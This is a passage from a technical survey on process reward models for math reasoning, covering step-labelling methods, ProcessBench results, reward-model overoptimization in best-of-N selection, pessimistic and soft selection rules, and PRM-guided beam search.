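$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{err}}\,a_{\text{ok}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{ok}}}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so it stays low if either one is low. One PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data accepted 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located the first error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones. The ordinary average of the two is 49.5, while F1 is 7.7. The overall score averages F1 over the four collections.

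The experts also found wrong steps in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with correct final answers, 18.8% of those for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. This makes Monte Carlo labels even less reliable on hard problems, because a continuation counts as a success even if it reaches the answer through bad reasoning.

The PRM that Wang and colleagues released scored 31.5 overall, with scores falling from 47.9 on GSM8K to 23.8 on Omni-MATH. A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5 overall. Its human labels covered only MATH problems, but it did better on the Olympiad problems than any PRM trained on automatic labels.

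### Three sources of labels compared

The Qwen team at Alibaba, which had built ProcessBench, first tried to train its own PRM with Monte Carlo labels and got poor results. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt and compares labels from Monte Carlo estimation, from a language model asked to judge each step (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct), and from people. The best-of-8 column shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks. Majority voting on the same samples scored 66.2%.

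| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they use identical solutions and differ only in the labels. The PRM trained on the judge's labels was 6.4 points better at finding errors. The PRM trained on human labels did better still with less than a third of the data, but the labels may not explain all of that improvement, because PRM800K also contains different solutions, chosen to be convincing.

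Difficulty explains much of the pattern. On GSM8K, where the completer seldom fails, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels was the best of the three, with an F1 of 74.0. On Omni-MATH it scored 19.8, against 36.1 for the PRM trained on the judge's labels and 44.3 for the one trained on human labels. It rejected nearly half of the correct solutions there, as one would expect if correct steps were often labelled 0 in training because the completer could not finish the problem.

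### Keeping only the labels on which two methods agree

The judge and the completer make different kinds of mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues combined them. They kept a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step, or both found none. This filter would remove both bakery solutions above, assuming the judge labelled them correctly, because the Monte Carlo labels put the first error at the wrong step in one and mark an error in the other, which has none. About 40% of the solutions in the Qwen data passed the filter. A PRM trained on these was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels.

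After filtering, hard labels produced clearly better PRMs than soft labels. On unfiltered data the two had given similar PRMs, probably because noise hid any difference. A soft label of 0.875 on a correct step trains the PRM to score that step below 1, which blurs the distinction between correct and incorrect steps. The most lenient rule, which marked a step wrong only if all eight continuations failed, worked best. Performance fell steadily as the researchers required more continuations to succeed before marking a step correct.

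For the final models they labelled 3 million solutions, of which 1.5 million passed the filter. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached an F1 of 73.5 and the 72-billion-parameter version 78.3, both well above the 56.5 from training on PRM800K. Later papers use these models as baselines. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was already better at finding errors, scoring 87.9 when prompted to find the first one. But a PRM of this type takes much less compute to run, because it scores every step in a single pass without generating text.

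A wrong label can still pass the filter if the judge misses an error and the completer happens to correct it. The filter probably also removes many unusual or difficult solutions, where the two methods are most likely to disagree and a PRM most needs training examples.

### Why best-of-N can flatter a PRM

In the comparison above, best-of-8 accuracy and F1 rank the Qwen data and PRM800K in opposite orders. The best-of-8 scores span only one point and all fall below majority voting, so the reversal could be chance. But Zhang and colleagues give a reason to expect it. Best-of-N counts only final answers, so a PRM gains nothing by correctly rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step, and it may lose the point if it picks a wrong answer instead. A PRM that ignores the faulty step and scores the solution mainly by its answer is not penalised.

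They checked this on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. Averaged over the four collections, the Math-Shepherd PRM located the error in 13.9% of these solutions and the PRM800K model in 38.2%. The two final Qwen models located it in 53.9% and 58.1%, and no other open PRM in the test reached 50%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that four open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. They take this as a sign that developers who tune PRMs for best-of-N end up with something close to an ORM. The way the PRMs were trained may be enough to explain it. When a solution ends in a wrong answer, its value drops to 0 at the last step, as it does for the 36 dollars in the table, so a PRM that predicts value well should often give its lowest score there. This explanation fits another of their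 results, that PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels chose answers best when only the last score counted, whereas PRMs trained on human or judged labels did better with the product or the minimum of the scores.

Finding errors and choosing answers are separate skills. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM had twice the F1 of the company's ORM of the same size at finding errors (78.3 against 38.9), but its best-of-8 accuracy was only 0.4 percentage points higher (69.3% against 68.9%).

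### Getting by without the judge, the continuations or the answers

Qwen's recipe needs known answers, eight continuations per step and a large judge. Later researchers have tried to do without some of these. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, dropped the judge and corrected the Monte Carlo labels by other means. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, kept a judge but dropped the answers and the continuations. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* describes a method from June 2026 that uses only final answers.

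| Method | Known answers | Continuations | Separate judge | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest Link | yes | no | no | 40.2 |
| SCAN | yes | yes | no | 59.1 |
| ScalePRM | no | no | yes | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | yes | yes | yes | 73.5 |

None of the three beats the Qwen model at finding errors, but they use fewer resources or work where Qwen's method cannot. The gaps in scores reflect differences in training data and starting models as well as in labelling methods. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a similar result in a separate comparison, where its own method beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 4.2% on the MATH part of ProcessBench but the Qwen model had the best overall score.

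**Correcting Monte Carlo labels.** Ding and colleagues compared the labels from four completers with the human labels in ProcessBench. Labels that placed the error too early came mostly from problems the completer rarely solves. For a stronger completer, labels that placed it too late came mostly from problems it usually solves, since it repairs mistakes along the way. A useful warning sign is therefore the completer's self-confidence $s$, which is the share of its attempts at the whole problem that succeed. SCAN discards failed solutions to problems with a low $s$, and for the steps just before the apparent error it replaces the hard label with

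$$\min(\hat q_i / s,\ 1).$$

Dividing by $s$ adjusts for failures caused by the completer rather than by the step. If the completer solves the bakery problem 80% of the time, the step with the wrong division gets a label of 0.25 / 0.8 = 0.31, where the hard label was 1. The correct step with the 18 bags still gets a 0, because zero divided by $s$ is zero.

SCAN also saves computation by running continuations only for solutions that ended in a wrong answer. A completer with 1.5 billion parameters was enough to produce useful labels with 6% of the usual computation, and the F1 of the resulting PRMs rose from 19.9 to 59.1. The benefit of the correction seems to depend heavily on the data, though. When *The Weakest Link Tells It All* applied SCAN to the older Math-Shepherd solutions, F1 was 29.1, against 27.8 with uncorrected labels. Much of the original gain may have come from generating and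 selecting better solutions.

**Learning from final answers alone.** The Weakest Link method treats a solution as wrong if any part of it contains an error. For each step $t$ the PRM predicts $p_t$, the probability that the text so far contains one. Training combines these into a single prediction for the whole solution and compares it with whether the final answer was wrong:

$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

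The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly the worst steps dominate. For predictions of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, $\hat p$ is 0.65 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.89 with $\alpha = 0.2$. Taking the maximum, 0.9, failed in practice. The text up to the last step is the entire solution, so the PRM could predict the outcome from that alone, and its scores for earlier steps became meaningless. Giving every step some weight prevents this.

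On the Math-Shepherd solutions, this raised F1 from 27.8 to 40.2 without any continuations. The Qwen team got the same F1 from Monte Carlo labels on about twice as much data. The paper also proves that training recovers the true step labels if $\alpha$ is small enough, under a mild condition on the data. The main experiments used $\alpha = 1$, where no step can have more than 2.72 times the weight of another, so the proof probably does not apply to them. Right answers reached through wrong steps also break the method's central assumption. Such answers are most common on hard problems, and the method's F1 on Omni-MATH was only 19.9.

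**Voting among judgements.** For ScalePRM, Qwen3-32B checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps by hand to test this method. A single check agreed with their labels on 76% of steps, and the majority vote agreed on 89%. The vote should have reached about 98% if the 16 checks made their mistakes independently. Qwen3-32B therefore seems to repeat many of the same mistakes, which more votes won't remove.

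The resulting PRM scored 67.5, up from 63.9 with single checks. Showing the judge the known answer lowered the score to 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that a judge shown the answer tends to approve bad steps in solutions that end correctly and to fault good steps in those that don't. The 1.1-point difference is small, but it suggests that a judge of this quality loses little without the answers, which matters most for problems with no known answer. A PRM that wrote out its reasons before each verdict scored 65.7, slightly less than one that gave only the verdicts.

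### Training with no labels at all

Gadetsky and colleagues went further and used no human labels, known answers or written judgements. They inserted a plus or minus sign after each step and used the probability that an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, assigned to each sign. If the model gives the plus sign probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.40 after the four steps of the bakery solution with the slip, a first error at step three scores 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.60. A first error at step four scores 0.15, and no error at all scores 0.10. The highest score correctly places the first error at step three.

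Language models judge more reliably when given several cases together, so the method joins many solutions into one long text and scores all their signs at once. The signs on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. But the model assigns a very high probability to any text in which every solution has the same verdict, whatever the steps contain, so Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a correction. They then trained a PRM to choose the error positions with the highest joint score. The trained PRM processes one solution at a time, like any other PRM.

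On ProcessBench it was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same language model scoring solutions separately, with the largest gains on the two Olympiad-level collections. In best-of-8 selection it was competitive with PRMs trained on human labels. When it chose among 256 solutions from a very small policy model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it beat majority voting by up to 6.9 points. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 for a supervised PRM. It was trained on the solutions in PRM800K without their labels, but OpenAI had picked many of those solutions with the help of a PRM trained on human judgements. The choice of examples therefore depended partly on human effort, and it is not yet known how well the method does on unselected solutions.

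### False positives

Even a PRM trained on good labels can accept too many wrong steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on PRMBench, another set of labelled steps. The PRM accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps and rejected 4.3% of the correct ones. The paper's remedy, PRISM, trains on pairs of next steps, one correct and one incorrect, that follow the same beginning. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes their scores apart. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs, and the researchers raised the total to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. Such a step may be true but comes too early, so the PRM has to judge whether it follows from the steps before it.

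PRISM accepted 47.1% of the wrong steps and rejected 12.7% of the correct ones. A stricter threshold on the old PRM would also have reduced the first error while increasing the second, but across the range of thresholds, PRISM had a lower rate of one error for a given rate of the other. Extra data alone helped little. With the usual loss on single steps, the PRM still accepted 67.0% of the wrong ones. As a side effect of its training, PRISM may penalise policy models that skip obvious steps.

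The paper argues that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Consider a reward model that only accepts or rejects whole solutions. It accepts a share $f$ of the wrong ones and rejects a share $m$ of the right ones, and the policy model is right with probability $p$. With many samples, best-of-N amounts to a random choice among the accepted solutions, so its accuracy approaches

$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}.$$

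If $f = 0$, the limit is 1 for any $m$, and false negatives only increase the number of samples needed. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* proves this case and the case where $m = 0$. Real PRMs make both kinds of error, so a higher $m$ also lowers the limit. PRISM still does better than the Qwen model. If both models' error rates applied to whole solutions, and the policy model were right 30% of the time, the limit would be 44% with PRISM and 37% with the Qwen model.

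## Best-of-N with a flawed reward model: why quality can rise and then fall

If a reward model ranks solutions, extra samples can lower accuracy, because the highest score among thousands of samples may go to a wrong solution that the model overrates. This could explain the decline in accuracy that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond about 400 samples. Extra samples do no harm if the model only accepts or rejects solutions.

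### A gold model in place of people

Measuring the full rise and fall requires many judgements of true quality, which are expensive to collect from people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead defined true quality as the score given by a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels and served as proxies. A policy model with 1.2 billion parameters then generated N answers to each of a set of general instructions, a proxy picked the best answer, and the gold model scored that pick. As N grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

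Gao and colleagues plotted these scores against the distance between best-of-N's output and the policy model's ordinary output. They measured it by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Let $u$ be the share of the policy model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ answers it has density $Nu^{N-1}$, which piles up near 1. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

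$$\text{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

because $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/N$. If no two answers tie, the distance depends only on $N$. It is 1.4 at $N = 10$, 5.9 at $N = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 at $N = 60{,}000$.

With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the score is 0.83 at $N = 10$, peaks at 1.0 near $N = 150$, and falls to 0.95 at $N = 1{,}000$ and 0.66 at $N = 60{,}000$. The decline is slow because distance grows with the logarithm of $N$. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to 60,000.

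Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and reached higher gold scores. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the proxies, but training on four times as many new comparisons improved them substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found an explicit law for proxy size but not for the amount of data. A larger policy model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection but peaked at almost the same distance.

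One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At $N = 10$, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At $N = 100$, it picked an answer about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. At $N = 30{,}000$, it picked one about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. This is higher than the sponge's score, so the gold model is evidently flawed too. The experiment measures how selection makes the two reward models' scores diverge, and it does not detect errors that both models share.

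### Why rare errors at the top do most of the damage

Random noise alone does not explain the decline. Suppose that the score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true reward. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind wastes some of the selection but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to unusual answers, unlike those in the proxy's training data. A proxy might learn that longer answers are better, for example, and give its top scores to answers far longer than any it was trained on.

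Such answers can be very rare. Suppose that a policy model solves a problem correctly 30% of the time, and that the reward model gives every correct solution a high score and nearly every wrong one a low score. The exception is one sample in 1,000, which is wrong but gets a high score. The harm depends on whether that score is above those of the correct solutions or equal to them:

| N | Chance that the sample is present | Accuracy if it scores above correct solutions | Accuracy if it ties with them |
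|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 96.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% | 99.7% |

In the third column, accuracy peaks at 98.1% with 16 or 17 samples, then collapses. In the last column, the reward model makes the same number of mistakes, but a wrong solution can at best tie with hundreds of correct ones. Even if 7% of all samples were wrong solutions that tied with correct ones, accuracy would level off at 81%. Step-by-step search and reinforcement learning can also exploit errors of this kind.

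In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) make the same calculation for a system that first removes unsafe outputs with a learned filter and then returns the highest-scoring one left. If 1% of samples are unsafe outputs that pass the filter and outscore every safe one, the system returns an unsafe output 63% of the time at $N = 100$ and 99% at $N = 500$. They prove that this can happen however small the average errors of the filter and the reward model are.

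Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the general case through a calibration curve. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of solutions that outscore a share $u$ of the policy model's solutions. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

At $N = 64$, about half of the selected solutions come from the top 1% of scores. The usual tests of reward models average over the whole range of scores, so they can miss a defect in the top 1%. If two reward models have the same curve except in the top share $\delta$ of scores, and true reward lies between 0 and 1, their best-of-$N$ results differ by at most $1 - (1-\delta)^N$.

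How quality changes as N grows depends on the distribution of the reward model's errors. Gui and colleagues assume that true rewards are bounded and that errors don't depend on them. With normally distributed errors, best-of-N keeps improving. With Laplace errors, where very large errors are more common, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, where they are more common still, it eventually falls back to the quality of a single random sample, because the highest scores then come mostly from huge errors rather than good solutions. If errors are instead largest for bad solutions, best-of-N can do worse than random selection even when the errors are normally distributed. In one simulation where this happened, the reward model still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

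### Coverage and a pessimistic rule

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive how much quality a flawed reward model can cost. Their analysis uses two quantities. The error $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square difference between score and true reward on the policy model's ordinary samples. The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how rarely the policy model writes the solutions one would like to have:

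$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy model and $\pi^*$ an ideal one to compare it with. If $\pi^*$ writes only the policy model's correct solutions, in their usual proportions, then $C = 1/p$, where $p$ is the chance that a single sample is correct. A low $C$ therefore means good coverage.

For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most

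$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The first term shrinks as good solutions appear among the samples. The second grows because a larger draw is more likely to include a rare solution that the reward model badly overrates. The square root comes from the worst way to distribute a fixed average error. If all of the error falls on one in every $N$ samples, the reward model can overrate those samples by $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, and a draw of $N$ samples will probably include one.

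The best choice of $N$ is about $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which gives a shortfall of about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall much below $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. For $C = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the shortfall is about 0.07 and the limit is 0.02, so best-of-N can be clearly worse than necessary. The gap almost disappears in tasks where answers are only right or wrong, if $N$ is well chosen.

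Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each sampled solution a weight of

$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\hat r(y)$ is its score and $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. The algorithm chooses $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the samples, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. No solution can come out more than about $1 + 1/\beta$ times as often as the policy model writes it, however large $N$ is.

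In the example above, suppose ordinary wrong solutions score 0, correct ones 0.9 and the rare wrong one 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and many samples, the rule returns a correct solution 99.6% of the time, while best-of-N with 1,000 samples returns one 36.8% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the rule is too cautious and gives some weight to the ordinary wrong solutions, so accuracy drops to 68%. Accuracy would also be 68% if the reward model never made the rare mistake, so a badly chosen $\beta$ can lower accuracy even when the reward model is good.

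Huang and colleagues tested the rule with Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, and four reward models. Both methods could use up to 8,192 samples per problem. The table gives the percentage gain in accuracy over a single sample.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
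| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, the pessimistic rule turned a loss on GSM8K into a small gain. With the two reward models that did best on GSM8K, it lowered the score by 0.1 and 0.7, both within the margin of error. The comparison favours the pessimistic rule, because the researchers used the best value of $\beta$ for it but kept $N$ fixed for best-of-N. A smaller $N$ could have avoided some of the decline.

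Pessimism also provides no way to identify which high scores are wrong. Wachi and colleagues prove that a pessimistic rule limits how much selection can increase the share of unsafe outputs that passed the filter, but those outputs remain in the pool and the rule may still favour them.

### Softened selection

A simpler way to hedge is to make the highest score likely to win instead of certain to. Soft best-of-N draws one of the $N$ samples with probability

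$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda \hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda \hat r_j}}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives a random choice, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-N. Suppose a pool of 1,000 samples contains 300 correct solutions, 699 ordinary wrong ones and the rare wrong one, with the same scores as before. At $\lambda = 10$, the method returns a correct solution 99.1% of the time, since correct solutions outnumber the rare wrong one 300 to 1. At $\lambda = 1$, it does so only 51% of the time, because it too often picks one of the many low-scoring solutions.

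*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm for choosing the strength of selection. It uses a set of solutions with both scores and true rewards to find the point where stronger selection stops helping. It can tune $\lambda$, $N$ in ordinary best-of-N, or the single setting of Best-of-Poisson, a variant from the same paper that draws the number of samples at random.

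In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and true reward in the top 5%. From about $N = 50$, tuned soft selection gave a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-N. They also trained small proxies on labels from a larger reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done, and tuned selection again avoided the decline. When the proxy was wrong throughout, the best setting was to choose at random. If the reward model is good, correctly tuned selection still strongly favors high-scoring responses, and the main drawback is that calibration requires true rewards.

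The search for a best setting relies on a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose solutions are correct 20% of the time in the bottom half of scores, 70% between the 50th and 90th percentiles, 20% between the 90th and 99.9th, and 70% above that. Under the formula for $V(N)$, accuracy rises from 40% at $N = 1$ to 50% at $N = 3$, falls to 23% near $N = 45$, and recovers to 52% at $N = 1{,}000$. A developer who stops at the first drop may therefore miss a later improvement. Gui and colleagues prove the narrower result that the accuracy curve cannot turn more often than the calibration curve does, which allows for this case.

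A single soft-selection setting may not suit every purpose either. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots from images and instructions. With 75 candidates per choice, it helped only modestly, and no setting was best both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar solutions

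The pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues treats two solutions with the same score alike, even if one looks ordinary and the other bizarre. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the score of each solution according to how unfamiliar it is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary solutions from the policy model. The network predicts poorly on text unlike its training data, so its error $a(y)$ serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The method, which they call caution, returns the solution with the highest value of

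$$\hat r(y) - \lambda\, a(y).$$

The April 2026 test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy model and OASST as the reward model. The small network learned only from solutions to GSM8K training problems. BigBench-Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them outside mathematics. Each table cell gives the best accuracy at any $N$, then the accuracy at $N = 512$.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
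|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution raised the peak on GSM8K by 3.3 points and removed most of the decline. On the other two tasks, choosing the most familiar solution without using the reward model worked even better than caution. The reward model was evidently making the choices worse there, and familiarity, like majority voting, relies on what the policy model usually writes. The MATH-500 scores are also very low for this policy model, which suggests that the grader rejected many correct answers because of their format. In Yu and colleagues' examples, caution favours solutions in the required format, so some of the gain may come from formatting instead of better reasoning.

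The method needs no labelled answers, and its extra computation is of the same order as running the reward model. With a good reward model, the bigger drawback could be losing correct but unusual solutions, such as the one that solved the bakery problem by first counting 18 bags. These tests don't measure that loss, because performance declined at large $N$ with every reward model in the GSM8K comparison.

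### Checking the top scores before choosing N

Gui and colleagues tested in October 2026 whether the top of the calibration curve can predict where best-of-N will fail. They used public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering 13 reward models and five tasks: mathematics, two sets of exam questions, instruction following and short Python programs. For each combination, they used half of the data to compare the accuracy of the top four responses with the average. If the top four were less accurate, they capped $N$ at the value that had worked best, then measured the effect on the other half.

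Only 6 of the 65 combinations failed the check, all on the programming task. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, performance peaked at $N = 2$ and fell 5.9 points by $N = 32$. With three others, results were worse from the start. By $N = 32$, Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B were about 17 points worse than a random choice, and Nemotron-340B was 7.6 points worse, so a very large reward model can fail too.

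In the six failing combinations, the cap improved accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32, and soft selection improved it by just as much. Across all 65 combinations, the cap gained 0.85 points and soft selection 0.68. Ordinary accuracy at ranking pairs was about as good as the new check at predicting where a cap would help. The spread of the top scores, which requires no labels, was a poor predictor. That is a reason for caution about *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which estimates the shape of the top scores for each prompt to choose between greedy and pessimistic selection. However, Gui and colleagues could not compare the two methods directly.

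If a reward model passes the check, the cap leaves $N$ unchanged, so the main burden is obtaining labelled solutions for each combination of task, policy model and reward model. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for stopping early. Stopping early improved accuracy and saved computation on datasets where best-of-N accuracy declined, but did not improve accuracy where more samples kept helping.

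Gui and colleagues found no clear decline in accuracy on mathematics problems as $N$ grew when reward models read both the question and the answer. They tested four reward models on MATH-500 and GSM8K, using 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When one of them, from the Tulu 3 project, read only the answer, its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at $N = 4$ and fell 6.0 points by $N = 256$. The clear decline disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question in the usual chat format, so the change of format may have mattered more than the missing question.

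A check on 32 responses is also weak evidence of how well best-of-$N$ works at much larger values of $N$. An error confined to the top 0.1% of scores can change accuracy by at most 3.2 points at $N = 32$, but by up to 63 points at $N = 1{,}000$.

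## Compute-optimal search: steering a solution while it is written

Best-of-N writes every solution to the end, even one that goes wrong in its first line. With a PRM, a search can drop a bad start early and spend the tokens on a better one. Beam search is the most common method of this kind. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, ran it with $N$ candidates and a branching factor $M$:

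1. Sample $N$ first steps from the policy model.
2. Score each one with the PRM.
3. Keep the $N/M$ candidates with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Sample $M$ next steps from each survivor, which brings the number back to $N$.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the solutions end, for at most 40 rounds.

Weighted voting then picks an answer from the $N$ finished solutions. The table shows two rounds on the bakery problem (6 trays of 15 rolls, 40 sold loose, bags of 5 at 3 dollars), with $N = 4$ and $M = 2$. The scores are invented.

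| Round | Partial solution | PRM score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 15 = 90 rolls | 0.80 | yes |
| 1 | 6 × 15 = 80 rolls | 0.15 | no |
| 1 | 15 ÷ 5 = 3 bags per tray | 0.60 | yes |
| 1 | 6 + 15 = 21 rolls | 0.05 | no |
| 2 | 90 rolls; 90 − 40 = 50 left to pack | 0.90 | yes |
| 2 | 90 rolls; 40 ÷ 5 = 8 bags' worth sold loose | 0.70 | yes |
| 2 | 3 bags per tray; 6 × 3 = 18 bags | 0.45 | no |
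| 2 | 3 bags per tray; 3 × 3 = 9 dollars per tray | 0.30 | no |

The search wastes only one line each on the starts with 80 and 21 rolls. But it loses a sound method, counting in bags, because both candidates kept in the second round begin with the same first step. A variant called diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) splits the candidates into groups and keeps the best of each. With the first two starts in one group and the last two in another, DVTS would have kept the candidate with 18 bags.

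Choosing among candidates at each step can yield far more correct solutions than choosing among finished solutions. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the policy model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently. A single solution is then correct 11% of the time, and best-of-4 with a perfect reward model is correct 37% of the time. If a perfect PRM instead picks the best of four candidates at every step, 98% of solutions are correct, for about the same number of tokens as best-of-4.

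Real PRMs make mistakes, and beam search cannot recover a correct start after discarding it. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, analyse a version of beam search that ranks partial solutions by the policy model's own probabilities and uses a reward model only for the final choice. In their bounds, the difficulty of finding the best solution can grow exponentially with solution length for best-of-N, but only polynomially for beam search. The proof assumes that the correct start is always more probable than any other start of the same length. Under that assumption, always taking the most probable next token would also find the solution, so the result has little bearing on problems where the policy model usually starts badly.

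Lookahead search is meant to make the scores more reliable. Before a step is scored, the policy model writes up to $k$ further steps, always choosing the most probable text. The PRM's score at the end of this simulation is then used as the score for the original step. After "18 bags", for example, the policy model might subtract the loose rolls, which would raise the score, or multiply 18 by 3 straight away, which would lower it. Simulating these steps increases the compute from $N$ samples to $N(k+1)$, so with $k = 3$, a budget of 256 samples allows only 64 candidates.

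### Where search beat best-of-N and where it fell behind

Snell and colleagues used PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, on the same 500 MATH test problems as Lightman and colleagues. They first trained a PRM on PRM800K, but its errors were easy to exploit, even with best-of-N, probably because GPT-4 rather than PaLM 2-S* had written the solutions in that dataset. They then trained another PRM on Monte Carlo labels from their own policy model, so its scores estimate step value.

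With few samples, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. Its lead shrank as the number of samples grew towards 256, and it often ended up doing worse. Lookahead search generally did worse than both with the same amount of compute.

The average combines opposite trends at different levels of difficulty. Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 solutions to each problem and used the share that were correct to sort the problems into five equal groups by difficulty. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. In the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. In the hardest group, no method made much progress.

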